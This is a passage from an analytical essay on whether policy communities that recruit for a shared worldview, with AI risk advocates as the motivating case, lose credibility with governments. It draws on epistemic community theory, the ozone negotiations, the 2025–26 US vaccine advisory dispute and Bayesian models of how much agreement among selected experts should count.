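# Does screening for shared worldview undermine a policy community's credibility with governments?

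## What screening for a shared worldview means, and whose trust is at stake

A policy community is the set of researchers, advocates, funders and officials who work on one policy problem, such as tobacco control, road safety or nuclear arms control, and deal with each other regularly. Some of these communities screen for a shared worldview, which means they choose whom to hire, fund, admit or promote based partly on whether people share a set of values and beliefs about how the world works.

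Screening for a shared worldview could help or hurt a community's standing with governments. People who agree on their aims can work quickly and give officials a clear message, which an official with the same aims may welcome. But that official may also give their joint advice less weight, reasoning that people hired for their shared views would have agreed anyway.

The current case is AI risk advocacy, the effort to persuade governments to act against severe harm from advanced AI. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, was an early and large source of the advocates' money and staff, so officials have some reason to ask how much of the advocates' agreement is due to how they came together.

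### What a group can select for

A public health institute that hires people who want fewer deaths from smoking is screening for values. Nearly everyone passes, and the test doesn't determine what the institute will advise, because people who want fewer deaths can still disagree about taxes, bans and nicotine patches.

Screening for causal beliefs, or beliefs about what leads to what, narrows the range of likely conclusions more. If a road safety charity hires only people who think speed, more than drink or bad road design, causes most fatal crashes, its staff will probably recommend lower speed limits. Crash data could still show they were wrong, and they could still change their minds.

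A group can also select for standards of evidence. A body that reviews medicines might take on only people who trust randomised trials over doctors' experience. That doesn't determine its verdict on any particular drug, though a treatment that hasn't been through a trial will do badly. Professions screen like this all the time, through degrees and examinations.

An institute practises conclusion screening if it hires only people who already favour a ban on flavoured cigarettes. If it later tells the health ministry that its experts unanimously support a ban, the ministry learns almost nothing about cigarettes, because the institute chose its experts for that view.

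In *Introduction*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) defines an "epistemic community" as a group of experts who share values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim. He distinguishes them from an interest group by how they would respond to new findings that undermined their causal beliefs. The experts would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. The same test can be applied to conclusion screening. If every member was admitted for favouring the ban, it is hard to see who would call for withdrawing when new evidence counted against it.

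Screening for values, for causal beliefs and for conclusions are hard to keep separate in practice. If an institute hires only people who think flavours are what draws teenagers to smoking, support for a ban follows almost automatically, so screening for the causal belief has much the same effect as screening for the conclusion. Less visibly, interviewers can sincerely believe they are testing for values while treating the conclusion as proof of them ("nobody who cared about these deaths could oppose the ban").

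### How a group becomes uniform

An official who meets twenty like-minded people from the institute cannot conclude that anyone screened them. They may have selected themselves, because people apply to places that suit them and leave places that don't. They may also have arrived with different opinions and converged afterwards through conformity.

The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider combined several of these processes into a single cycle. As Jackson and Chung (2008) summarise it in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, an organisation attracts people who resemble its members, selects similar people from those who apply, and loses those who don't fit. Only the selection step is screening. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues tested whether people within an organisation become similar, using personality data on about 13,000 managers in 142 US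 organisations. They found that managers' personalities varied with the organisation they belonged to. However, personality is quite different from political belief, and theories in which organisations shape their members after they join predict the same result.

Haas describes both self-selection and conformity among policy experts. They tend to join groups that reflect their principles, and their ties to other members then strengthen their commitments and make it harder to recant. A newcomer with doubts about the ban might lose them after a year among colleagues who have none, or keep them but stop mentioning them.

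Outsiders can rarely tell which process they are looking at, and a lack of data is only part of the difficulty. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, the statisticians Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed that observation alone cannot in general separate homophily (people forming ties with others like themselves) from contagion (people influencing those they have ties with) without strong assumptions. If two friends at the institute both come out for the ban in the same spring, one may have persuaded the other, or whatever drew them both to the institute and to each other may have led each of them to the ban separately. An onlooker would see the same thing in both cases. Shalizi and Thomas also showed that imitation alone can produce a strong correlation between people's lasting traits and their choices, even when the trait has no bearing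 on the choice. If the institute's economists mostly favour the ban and its doctors mostly oppose it, their training might seem to explain the split even if each person merely copied their friends.

Insiders have better evidence about screening: the interview questions, the files on rejected candidates, and what recruits believed on their first day and three years later. Officials seldom see any of it, so an official who distrusts a uniform group is often guessing how it became uniform. A group can therefore lose credibility for screening it never did, or keep its credibility despite strict screening that nobody suspects.

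### Credibility, access and influence

Credibility is an official's willingness to believe a claim because of who makes it. Access is the chance to be heard by officials. Influence is a change in a government's decisions that would not have happened without the group. The three often go together, so it is easy to take one as proof of another.

Haas ties access to experts' training, prestige and reputation, and influence to their claims to knowledge. He also describes how access can come with little influence. Politicians sometimes want experts to justify a policy they have already picked for political reasons. The experts then work out details and help build support, and if the policy goes wrong the politicians can point to the advice and spread the blame. (Haas adds that experts brought in on these terms do sometimes move the policy towards goals the politicians never had in mind.)

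Experts can also lose their access to government without losing their expertise. In October 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency disbanded a panel of experts that was assessing the science on particulate pollution. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020), an advocacy organisation, recounts that it brought the panel's members back together a year later to review the latest research and advise the head of the agency. The members had lost their official role, but anyone who had believed them in 2018 had no new reason to doubt them in 2019.

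A group can have influence without credibility. For example, a hauliers' union that blocks the motorways may get a fuel tax cut from a minister who believes none of its figures.

Screening most directly affects a group's credibility, because it changes how much weight the group's claims deserve as evidence. It affects access only to the extent that officials invite people they believe, and officials have other reasons to invite or exclude people. A lost invitation is therefore weak evidence that officials have stopped believing the group. An official may drop an adviser she fully believes because the advice is inconvenient.

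### Government is several audiences

The government whose trust is at stake includes career officials, who stay through changes of party and have to make policies work, and political appointees, who arrive with an agenda. It also includes legislators and their staff, courts, and state or local governments with powers of their own. These groups can hold opposite views of the same organisation at the same time.

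This happened to the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the professional body of US children's doctors, in 2025 and 2026. The AAP admits people by profession and doesn't screen for worldview, but its case shows how far the audiences can diverge in their trust. At the end of July 2025, federal officials shut it and other medical associations out of the workgroups that support the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which makes national vaccine recommendations. In an email quoted by Newsday, officials called the associations "special interest groups" that could be expected to have a "bias" because of the people they represent. A health department spokesperson gave a broader account in Fierce Healthcare's *AMA, other major medical groups barred from CDC vaccine work groups*, saying that experts would still take part for their experience and expertise, "not because of what organization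 they are with". The spokesperson also alleged conformity on the old committee, saying that outside pressure to align with "vaccine orthodoxy" had discouraged hard questions.

Many state governments went the other way. In September 2025 only nine states had announced that they would stop following the federal recommendations for all childhood vaccines, according to *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. By 4 May 2026 the number was 27, counting the District of Columbia, and three more relied on another source for some vaccines, according to KFF's *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026). KFF's *Tracking State Actions on Vaccine Policy and Access* reports that states that turned to professional associations most commonly named the Academy and two others. The split largely followed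 party, but at least five of the 30 jurisdictions that looked elsewhere had Republican leaders, since only 25 of all 51 had Democratic ones.

The courts were another audience, with different questions to decide. The Academy sued to halt several federal vaccine decisions and the appointments of the committee's new members. On 16 March 2026 the court largely agreed with the Academy, holding that it was likely to win its case, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). The government appealed. Its lawyers argued in *Defendants' Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026), filed on 22 July, that the higher court might find that the plaintiffs had no standing to challenge the appointments, or that the appointments were not the kind of final decision a court can review. A judge can rule for or against the Academy on such points without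 considering whether its vaccine advice is sound.

Trust in scientists in general differs by party among US officials. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) surveyed about 3,500 members of the US political elite, including congressional staff, bureaucrats, judges and their clerks, and state and local officials, as well as lobbyists, journalists and executives outside government. Among Democrats, 96.0% trusted scientists at least partly to create unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of Republicans. The gap was wider for the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which 61.2% of Democrats and 22.8% of Republicans rated "very trustworthy" on public policy. Because these comparisons are between parties, they don't show whether a career official and an appointee of the same party would differ. But they are enough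 to show that a group's credibility with "government" can change with an election, even if the group itself has done nothing new.

### What would show that screening was the cause

If the institute that hires only supporters of the ban loses its standing with the health ministry, its hiring may be the reason. But the minister may just dislike the ban, or object to the institute's funding, which may come from a company that sells nicotine patches. These factors tend to occur together. A donor who wants a ban will fund an institute whose staff want one and whose reports recommend one, so an official who turns against the institute is turning against its donor, staff and recommendations all at once.

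The cleanest evidence would come from an experiment on officials. They would all read the same report, from an institute described as having the same funder and equally qualified staff, and only a sentence about how the institute recruits would vary. If officials who read that it hires people because they already support the ban believe the report less, then screening has reduced its credibility. Other versions of the sentence could test whether screening for values has a different effect from screening for conclusions.

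*Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2025) reports a similar experiment on another subject. More than 17,000 people in 12 democracies read a description of a local council. Some read about an all-male council, some about a council of four men and four women, and some about the same balanced council with the added detail that a rule had required parties to run equal numbers of men and women. Since the two balanced councils had the same make-up, any difference in how people viewed them came from the stated rule. The rule made people view the council less favorably, but the effect was often small and statistically insignificant, and people far preferred either balanced council to the all-male one. Gender quotas are very different from ideological hiring, so the experiment's design is more applicable here than its result.

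Other experiments show why the message has to stay fixed. *Industry-Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate* (2020) reports one in which participants judged imaginary advisory boards to the Environmental Protection Agency that varied in their recommendations and in their shares of industry and academic scientists. Participants thought that boards full of industry scientists were keener to protect business, but the make-up of a board had no effect on how legitimate they found it. Stricter recommendations made a board seem more legitimate.

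The advisers' identity does seem to matter when researchers leave out the advice itself. *Public perception of scientists* (Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum, 2023) asked US adults about scientists as advisers to local government without saying what the scientists would advise, and found that party identification and professional characteristics weighed heavily. *Beyond Neutrality* (Zenklusen, Krishnan and Bertsou) varied the home towns and academic disciplines of an expert panel's members in two British experiments with 2,503 and 3,000 participants. More varied panels won more trust, though the gain was smaller among right-leaning participants. Perhaps people rely on the advisers' identity mainly when they don't yet know the advice.

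The participants in all of these experiments were members of the public, and officials may well react differently. Officials deal with the same groups for years and can check past advice against what happened. Furnas and colleagues found that political elites trust scientists substantially more than likely voters of their own party do, which is enough reason not to infer officials' reactions from the public's.

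Without an experiment on officials, the next best evidence would come from a case where only one thing changes. For example, a group's hiring rule might become public while its message and funders stay the same. That group could then be compared with a similar one that has the same message and funders but recruits more widely. It also matters which officials lose trust in the group. If people hired for their conclusions make poor witnesses, officials who favour the ban have as much reason to discount them as officials who oppose it. If only opponents discount them, dislike of the message is the more likely explanation.

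Officials' stated reasons are limited evidence of their motives. The federal health officials who removed the American Academy of Pediatrics cited bias, but the Academy also opposed the department's vaccine changes, and bias is an easier reason to give in an email than disagreement.

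## Why theories of expert influence expect shared beliefs to help

Political scientists who study expert advice have mostly treated shared belief as a strength. Haas defines an epistemic community by its members' shared beliefs. He expects them to share four things: values that give them a reason to act; causal beliefs, drawn from analysing the problem, that link possible policies to outcomes; standards of evidence that they set themselves; and a policy aim, which they presumably pursue because they think it will make people better off.

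Haas uses shared values to distinguish an epistemic community from a profession. Economists share methods and much of their knowledge, but they don't all agree on what policy should achieve, so economists as a whole are only a profession. A subgroup that does agree, such as the Keynesians, can be an epistemic community. By this standard, the staff of an institute that hires only people who want fewer deaths from smoking can still be an epistemic community.

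Haas also expected common beliefs to help experts resist pressure. An adviser working alone may shade her advice to suit a minister or help her career. Members of a community with firm values and causal beliefs have a reason to resist, and colleagues who will support them. Haas mentions corporate atmospheric scientists who stuck to their findings against their company's immediate economic needs, and C. Everett Koop, a US Surgeon General who personally opposed abortion but didn't give in to political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. Koop relied on his professional knowledge despite both the pressure and his own values, and a group that shared only values would lack that check.

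### From uncertainty to routine

Haas's explanation of how experts gain influence over policy starts with uncertainty. A government usually has its routines and knows who its allies are. But after a shock, such as a disaster or an unexpected scientific finding, officials may not know what would work, or even which policy would serve their own interests. They turn to experts because more data won't help them much unless someone can explain how the process works and what each option would probably lead to.

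The experts then explain what causes the problem, who stands to gain or lose, and which options wouldn't work. Officials still make the choice, but from a shorter list shaped by the experts' beliefs. Over time, members of the community take up posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats. These offices come to routinely handle the problem according to the community's view, which can last until a new crisis casts doubt on it.

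Agreement among the experts helps throughout. Haas observes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into rival camps, politicians tend to settle the issue on political grounds. If the experts agree, a minister who would rather ignore them has no rival expert to cite. Members who share beliefs also tend to push in the same direction without much coordination once they hold posts in several offices.

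None of this requires the experts to be right. Haas says he is concerned with their influence, not with whether their advice is correct, and that a consensus isn't necessarily true. He also doubts that outsiders could always evaluate claims that have passed a community's own tests. An official therefore has to trust the group to notice its own mistakes, which is harder if the group turns away the people most likely to point them out.

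### The ozone negotiations

Haas's own case study is the effort to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and many other products. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in the stratosphere. Haas drew on more than 35 interviews in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) to trace how atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers pushed governments to act on the evidence.

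UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the people Haas had in mind. Rowland and Molina were at the University of California, Irvine, and other scientists were at Harvard, the University of Michigan, NASA, the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Germany and the British Antarctic Survey. Several members had direct power over policy. Mostafa Tolba, a microbiologist, ran the United Nations Environment Programme, and Lee Thomas ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). John Negroponte and Richard Benedick were senior officials in the State Department bureau that handled international environmental affairs.

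They agreed that CFC emissions were depleting the ozone layer and that governments should regulate them. Much of the argument depended on computer models of the stratosphere that few ministers could have checked themselves. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes take place there. Most models included about 150 of these or fewer, and they projected ozone levels a hundred years ahead. The results were very sensitive to assumptions. Raising the assumed growth in CFC emissions from 1.2% to 2.5% a year increased the projected effects on public health by 90%.

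The United States banned CFC spray cans in 1978, while DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, refused to admit there was a problem, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*. In May 1985, a British Antarctic Survey team reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty restricting CFCs, in September 1987. The head of the EPA called for a total ban a year later, twelve European countries decided on one in March 1989, and 93 countries agreed to one in June 1990. In Haas's view, the experts mattered most through their effect on the US government and DuPont, because once those two had acted, every other government and company faced a different situation.

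The scientists and officials on the list worked for nine organisations, so no single employer could have screened them all. But Haas counted them as a group because they agreed. In his introduction to the theory, he suggests identifying members by checking whether their models share the same key variables and equations. An atmospheric scientist with serious doubts would fall outside the community by definition. An official assessing a group that screens would most want to know how its members came to agree, but the theory starts from their agreement and explains less about how it arose.

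Other researchers doubt that expert agreement drove the outcome. For *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, Grundmann (2002) interviewed Robert Watson, a NASA physicist on Haas's list. Watson recalled that when there were six separate assessments of the ozone problem in the early 1980s, industry and others looked at their differences rather than at what they had in common. Watson led an effort to produce a single international report, which first came out in 1986. Grundmann accepts that the international reports gave CFC controls scientific legitimacy, but argues that public concern, created by a network of campaigners and outspoken scientists, mattered much more. US scientists travelled abroad to make the case for controls. American environmentalists campaigned so effectively in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to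 restrain them.

The dates give Grundmann some support, since the American ban on spray cans came eight years before the first joint report. He also points to climate policy. The people who designed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, concluded from ozone that scientists should first reach a consensus. They largely managed it, and the United States still withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. But cutting greenhouse gases threatened far more of the economy than cutting CFCs did, so the comparison doesn't prove that consensus was useless on ozone. Grundmann had already rejected both of the usual single-cause explanations, DuPont's search for profits and the experts' consensus, in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (1998). The experts' agreement, their official posts and the publicity were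 all present in the ozone case, so that case alone can't show how much each contributed.

### Cohesion, and the condition attached to it

The political scientist Mai'a Davis Cross (2013) argues in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that epistemic communities vary in strength, whereas researchers have usually assumed that one either exists or doesn't. She hypothesises that more cohesive communities have more influence. When recognised experts take the same position, she reasons, others often see it as more legitimate because it reflects a well-reasoned consensus among the people best placed to know.

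Cross would judge a community's cohesion by how it selects and trains its members, how often and how well they meet, what professional norms they share, and how far they have a common culture. Each is a matter of degree, and a community can be weak on one and still be strong overall. By selection she means tough competition for places and promotion, which ensures that those who succeed are highly expert, and she doesn't suggest selecting people for their opinions.

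Her main examples come from the European Union. The EU's Military Committee consists of three-star generals and admirals who represent the member states. In interviews in 2009, they told Cross that they had no trouble agreeing on their joint military advice, which she attributes to their similar training and careers. They played a large part in writing a 2005 long-term plan for European defence, which the member states accepted and implemented. When a government's firm instructions conflict with the consensus, its representative will often send a deputy to the meeting to read them out. Similarly, the member states' ambassadors to the EU tend to spend their effort persuading their governments of the benefits of common action, even though they have every incentive to bargain hard for their own countries.

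These examples show that a cohesive group can form even among people whose job is to represent competing national interests, but they are much weaker evidence that cohesion produces influence. Cross doesn't compare the generals with a less cohesive committee, and she leaves that test to future research. The generals also sat on an official advisory committee, so they would have been heard anyway. And because each government chose its own representative, nobody could have selected the committee as a whole for shared views.

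Cross argues that experts lose authority with the decision-makers they are trying to persuade if their policy goals derive from some motive other than their expert knowledge. In her example, a gathering of "Free Tibet" activists is probably not an epistemic community, because its members act on a moral imperative rather than professional expertise. She adds that a consensus can be especially powerful when it comes from high-status experts who seem free from political interference.

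Her hypothesis and her condition together imply that the danger comes from screening. Cohesion helps a group because officials attribute its agreement to expertise. Screening may well make a group more cohesive, but it also gives officials another explanation for the agreement, and so a reason to discount it.

Screening recruits for shared values can satisfy Cross's condition because it leaves the choice of policy open, but screening for policy conclusions breaks it. An institute that hires only supporters of a flavour ban, for example, has settled its policy goal before its experts start work. Each expert may have reached that view through careful research elsewhere, but they all agree because of the hiring rule.

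It is less clear whether Haas's theory supports screening for causal beliefs. He requires a community's members to share such beliefs, but he also expects them to have reached those beliefs by analysing the problem. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, reads him as expecting a community to withdraw its advice only when it can't resolve a serious challenge to those beliefs among its members. An organisation that admits only people who hold a particular causal belief makes such a challenge less likely to come from its own members.

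Officials can't always tell whether a group meets Cross's condition, especially when nobody can test the knowledge itself. Cross cites Emanuel Adler's study of the American arms control experts whose ideas shaped the 1972 treaty on antiballistic missiles. Their scenarios of nuclear war could only be hypothetical, yet policymakers treated their theory as proven. Any group's advice is also unlikely to come purely from knowledge. In a survey Dunlop describes, the policy preferences of nuclear scientists in the United States and Europe depended partly on their national context and on how far left or right they were politically. An official who suspects that values have influenced an expert's advice will often be right, even if nobody screened the expert for those values.

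### Experts who agreed and didn't get their way

Ikenberry (1992), in *A world economy restored*, studied the part economists played in the postwar economic settlement that British and American officials worked out during the Second World War. Cross presents the settlement as a success for expert agreement, because a community of Keynesian economists and officials from both countries won their governments over in the negotiations that led to the Bretton Woods agreement on international money. Haas treats the same study as a limiting case, because the experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict.

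Trade was not such an area. Ikenberry describes State Department officials who wanted to rebuild an open trading system, and British officials in the wartime cabinet who wanted to ensure full employment and were considering keeping imperial preference, the system of lower tariffs within the British Empire. The economists' expertise couldn't settle a dispute over which goals should come first, however well they agreed among themselves. If that is true more generally, shared belief helps experts most on questions where politicians don't yet have strong views.

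Experts who agree can also fail to influence policy on a fairly technical subject. *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (Löblová, 2018) looks at health technology assessment, which evaluates medical treatments to help governments decide what to pay for. The method's European advocates closely fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community. They think public money should go only to treatments that are effective or cost-effective, that decisions based on evidence distribute resources better, and that analysts can measure what a treatment is worth. They also want governments to adopt the method.

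In Poland, where such a community emerged around 2002, its members organised workshops and training for officials from the health ministry and the body that pays for care. Once some key members had gained influence in the ministry, they convinced the minister that the method would solve two urgent problems: complying with an EU directive and deciding which health services belonged in the basic benefit package. A Czech community that emerged around 2011 pursued the same goal, but the Czech Republic did not institutionalise the method.

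Löblová gives several possible reasons for such failures in her discussion of a similar delay at EU level. The experts may never have won over the key decision-makers, or other groups may have opposed them or offered better ideas. The community may not have been cohesive enough. Decision-makers may also have felt no need for the advice because they had no crisis or urgent problem it would solve. That last possibility is a problem for theories that attribute influence to a group's internal qualities, since a perfectly united group could still fail if no minister had a problem it could help with. The Czech case shows that meeting Haas's definition isn't enough for influence, but it doesn't refute Cross, because the Czech experts may have been less cohesive than the Polish ones.

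Comparisons like this are rare, which weakens the case for shared belief. A researcher who starts from a successful treaty and works back to the experts behind it will find united experts who succeeded but miss those who failed, so a collection of such studies can't show whether united groups succeed more often than divided ones. Cross complains that most research consists of single cases. She also describes a study of the EU's acid rain policy in which Anthony Zito, a sceptic, deliberately chose an easy test. Dunlop found 638 works that cited Haas's introduction, but few had identified a community by the four kinds of shared belief. Many used the term "epistemic community" for any group of experts who give policy advice.

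Haas wanted researchers to compare countries where a community was active with countries where it wasn't, and to look at policy before and after the community became involved. One study of failure, *Halted Diffusion* (Löblová 2016), examines how domestic expert communities affected the non-adoption of health technology assessment agencies in Central and Eastern Europe.

### Allies and opponents

Officials sometimes face two united groups of experts. Dunlop describes research by Jeremy Youde on South Africa, where one community of AIDS experts confronted a "counter-epistemic community" that understood the disease in a fundamentally different way and recommended radically different policies. Because both groups were united, officials could not use cohesion to judge which was right.

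The advocacy coalition framework, developed by the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith, treats rivalry of this sort as normal. It divides people active on an issue into competing coalitions, each of which can include officials, legislators, campaigners, journalists and researchers. Members of a coalition share beliefs and coordinate their actions, often for a decade or more. The framework also ranks beliefs by how hard they are to change, and Dunlop notes that Haas's approach doesn't. People hardly ever give up their basic values. They seldom change their minds about a problem's main cause or the kind of policy it needs, but they do revise their views on details, such as the right level of a tax.

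In this framework, shared beliefs hold allies together because people trust information from those who see the problem as they do. Shared beliefs also lead people to distrust opponents. Coalition members tend to see the other side as more powerful and more malicious than it is, which Sabatier and his colleagues named the "devil shift". Consistent with this, a scientist from a non-governmental organisation described the opposing groups in the ozone dispute as "Martians" with "a different standard of values", in an interview with Haas for *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*.

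The frameworks also make different assumptions about officials. Haas assumes that an official is uncertain and looks for someone who understands the problem. In the coalition framework, many officials have already taken a side. An official who supports a flavour ban may trust an institute more for hiring only people who support one, since she can be sure where its staff stand, while an official who opposes the ban would distrust the institute regardless of how it recruited.

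According to Cross's survey of the literature, Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith think experts are more persuasive when respected quantitative data exist and when the issue concerns natural systems, such as the environment, rather than social ones. The ozone issue met both conditions.

If Haas is right, a group with a shared worldview should do best with officials who have no settled view, and keep its standing when another party takes power, as long as its knowledge still seems sound. If Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith are right, its standing should depend on how much power its coalition has. Each account may fit the same issue at different times, because a technical question that few politicians care about can later divide the parties. A group that recruited for shared belief while its issue was obscure would still be like-minded when the parties took sides, and its new opponents in government could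 cite its hiring against it.

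## How much agreement is worth when members were chosen for agreeing

Haas and Cross expect united experts to influence officials. How much their agreement should count depends on how likely they would have been to agree if they were wrong. An official who can roughly estimate that likelihood can use Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, to decide how far to trust the agreement.

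Suppose a health ministry official thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that banning flavoured cigarettes would reduce teenage smoking. An expert who studies a claim like this endorses it with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. An endorsement is therefore 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as likely if the claim is true, so when she hears one she multiplies her odds by 1.75, which raises her estimate from 20% to about 30%.

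If ten experts work independently and all endorse the claim, she multiplies her odds by 1.75 ten times, or by about 269 in total. Her odds are now about 67 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. Each endorsement alone was weak evidence, but ten independent experts would all endorse a false claim only about once in 9,500 times.

Now suppose the institute admitted all ten because they already endorsed the claim. The official would have met ten supporters whether or not the ban works, so the factor is 1 and she should stay at 20%. This holds even if the experts are honest and competent. Each may have excellent reasons for endorsing the claim, but she can't learn that from the number who endorse it.

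If the institute admitted only seven of the ten for their view, the other three answers still count as evidence. Their combined factor is 1.75 cubed, or 5.4, which brings her estimate to 57%. She doesn't need to know which three members they came from, since all ten gave the same answer.

Screening for values can also do a lot of damage. The institute might hire people who care intensely about teenage smoking and are quick to endorse anything that might reduce it. If they endorse true claims with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.8, each endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 1.125. Ten endorsements multiply the odds by 3.2, which raises the official's confidence to 45%. The harm comes from the higher rate of endorsing false claims. If people who care more are just as hard to convince as anyone else, the rates stay at 0.7 and 0.4, and screening for values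 does no harm.

A single dissenter also matters more in the value-screened group. In either group, an expert who declines to endorse the claim halves the odds that it is true. With nine experts in favour and one against, the official would be 95% confident in the claim if the experts were unscreened, but only 27% confident if the institute had screened them for values.

### The cost of mere suspicion

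Officials seldom know how a group recruited its members. If our official thinks there is a 1% chance that the institute picked all ten people for their view, and a 99% chance that they are ordinary independent experts, her confidence drops from 98.5% to 48%. With a 5% suspicion, it would drop to 28%.

Even when a claim is true, ten independent experts in this example all endorse it only about once in 35 times. A group picked for its view is unanimous every time, so unanimity is a sign of screening. After meeting ten supporters, the official who began with a 5% suspicion that the institute had picked them for their view should be about 90% sure of it.

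This depends heavily on how hard the question is. If independent experts endorsed true claims with probability 0.95 instead of 0.7, unanimity would be quite normal when the claim was true, and an official with a 1% suspicion would still reach 94% confidence. Suspicion therefore reduces the value of agreement most on questions where competent people would ordinarily disagree.

### Copying compared with selection

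In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers the related problem of whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but they add nothing to what he has already told us.

Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Once the official knows that X endorses a claim, Y's endorsement adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. A blind follower adds nothing, and neither does someone who agrees with X 80% or 40% of the time if that rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

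Selection for a conclusion is worse for the official than blind copying. If nine of the ten experts simply follow the tenth, who studied the question independently, the tenth still counts, and she moves from 20% to 30%. If the institute hired all ten for their view, she doesn't move at all. (The founder who wrote the hiring rule may have reached her own view independently, in which case her opinion counts once.)

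If X and Y know each other well, Y's agreement with X can still pass Goldman's test. Y might have run a separate experiment, or might have listened to X's reasons, thought of objections X had missed, and found that the objections failed. In both cases Y could have caught a mistake X made. Goldman thinks laypeople can often presume some independence among scientists because scientists criticise each other's work. An institute that turns away critics weakens that presumption, even if nobody on its staff copies anyone.

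Coady disputes Goldman's argument in *When experts disagree*, saying that the principle behind it isn't true in general and that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. An official should ask whether the followers chose their guru with care. If they did, and would have left him had he been unreliable, then their following him is some evidence that he is reliable.

Goldman also concludes that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or more independent. He wouldn't side with scientific creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous, because he thinks they depend more on their opinion leaders. The same effect appears in the official's example, where the ten value-screened experts brought her to 45%. If two unscreened experts then decline to endorse the claim, she falls to 17%, below where she started.

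### The effective number of opinions

Experts often give officials a number instead of a yes or no, such as the percentage by which a ban would cut teenage smoking. The usual measure of dependence is then the correlation between their errors, written ρ. It is 0 if one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if they all make the same error.

If each estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of n independent estimates has a variance of σ²/n. Correlation between the errors raises this to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average is then only as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

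n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Fifty experts whose errors correlate at 0.3 therefore count as 50/15.7, or about 3.2, independent experts. Another fifty like them would barely help, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 3.3. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that, for estimates with normally distributed errors, the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly when the sources are dependent. One equally good outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's would add more than any number of further insiders could, raising the total from 3.2 to 4.2.

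The formula holds only if all the experts are equally precise, every pair has the same correlation, and the estimates are right on average. If an institute's hiring makes its whole staff too optimistic about bans by the same amount, averaging doesn't remove that error, and the formula overstates the group's accuracy. The formula also doesn't apply directly to the yes-or-no example, which needs its own calculation.

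An official isn't told the value of ρ. She could estimate it from a group's past forecasts if enough of them have come due, but on a new question she would mostly be guessing. An unscreened group wouldn't necessarily have a ρ of zero, either. Goldman points out that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third expert, even if they have never influenced each other. If fifty ordinary specialists have errors that correlate at 0.1, they count as about eight and a half independent ones. Screening then reduces the count from eight and a half to three, rather than from fifty to three.

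### Testimony and argument

All of these discounts apply to testimony, which is a claim the official accepts because of who makes it. The institute can instead give the ministry its calculations, along with sales figures and school surveys from a city that banned flavoured cigarettes, so that a ministry statistician can redo the work. Whether the result holds up doesn't depend on how the institute hired the people who produced it. The same is true of a mathematical proof, or of a demonstration that officials can repeat themselves.

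I think of this as the main reply to the whole worry about screening.

 It is a strong reply when officials can follow the argument, and a weaker one when they can't.

Goldman distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can convince a layperson. In direct justification, the listener comes to see that the premises are true and support the conclusion. In indirect justification, she can't judge the premises, but she infers from how the expert argues that he probably knows more than his opponent. He may answer every objection, for example, while his opponent leaves several unanswered. The speaker is irrelevant only in direct justification, so an official who relies on the indirect kind is still judging a person. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

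Checking an argument also doesn't reveal what the group left out. If an institute whose staff all want the ban sent the ministry data from the one city where teenage smoking fell, and not from four others where it didn't, the official could redo every calculation and find nothing wrong. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Friedberg and colleagues found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove bias, because companies may have had more promising drugs to study, but it shows that research reports, like opinions, can vary with who is behind them. An official who wants to know what is missing would learn more by asking the institute's opponents than by rechecking its calculations.

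Predictions are useful here because they become easy to check later. Goldman's example is a claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130. Only specialists can assess the claim now, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day by looking up. He suggests that an expert's record on such claims may be a layperson's best evidence. A good record counts in a screened group's favour as much as in anyone else's, provided the group didn't choose which predictions to publish after seeing the results.

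### When the evidence persuaded everyone

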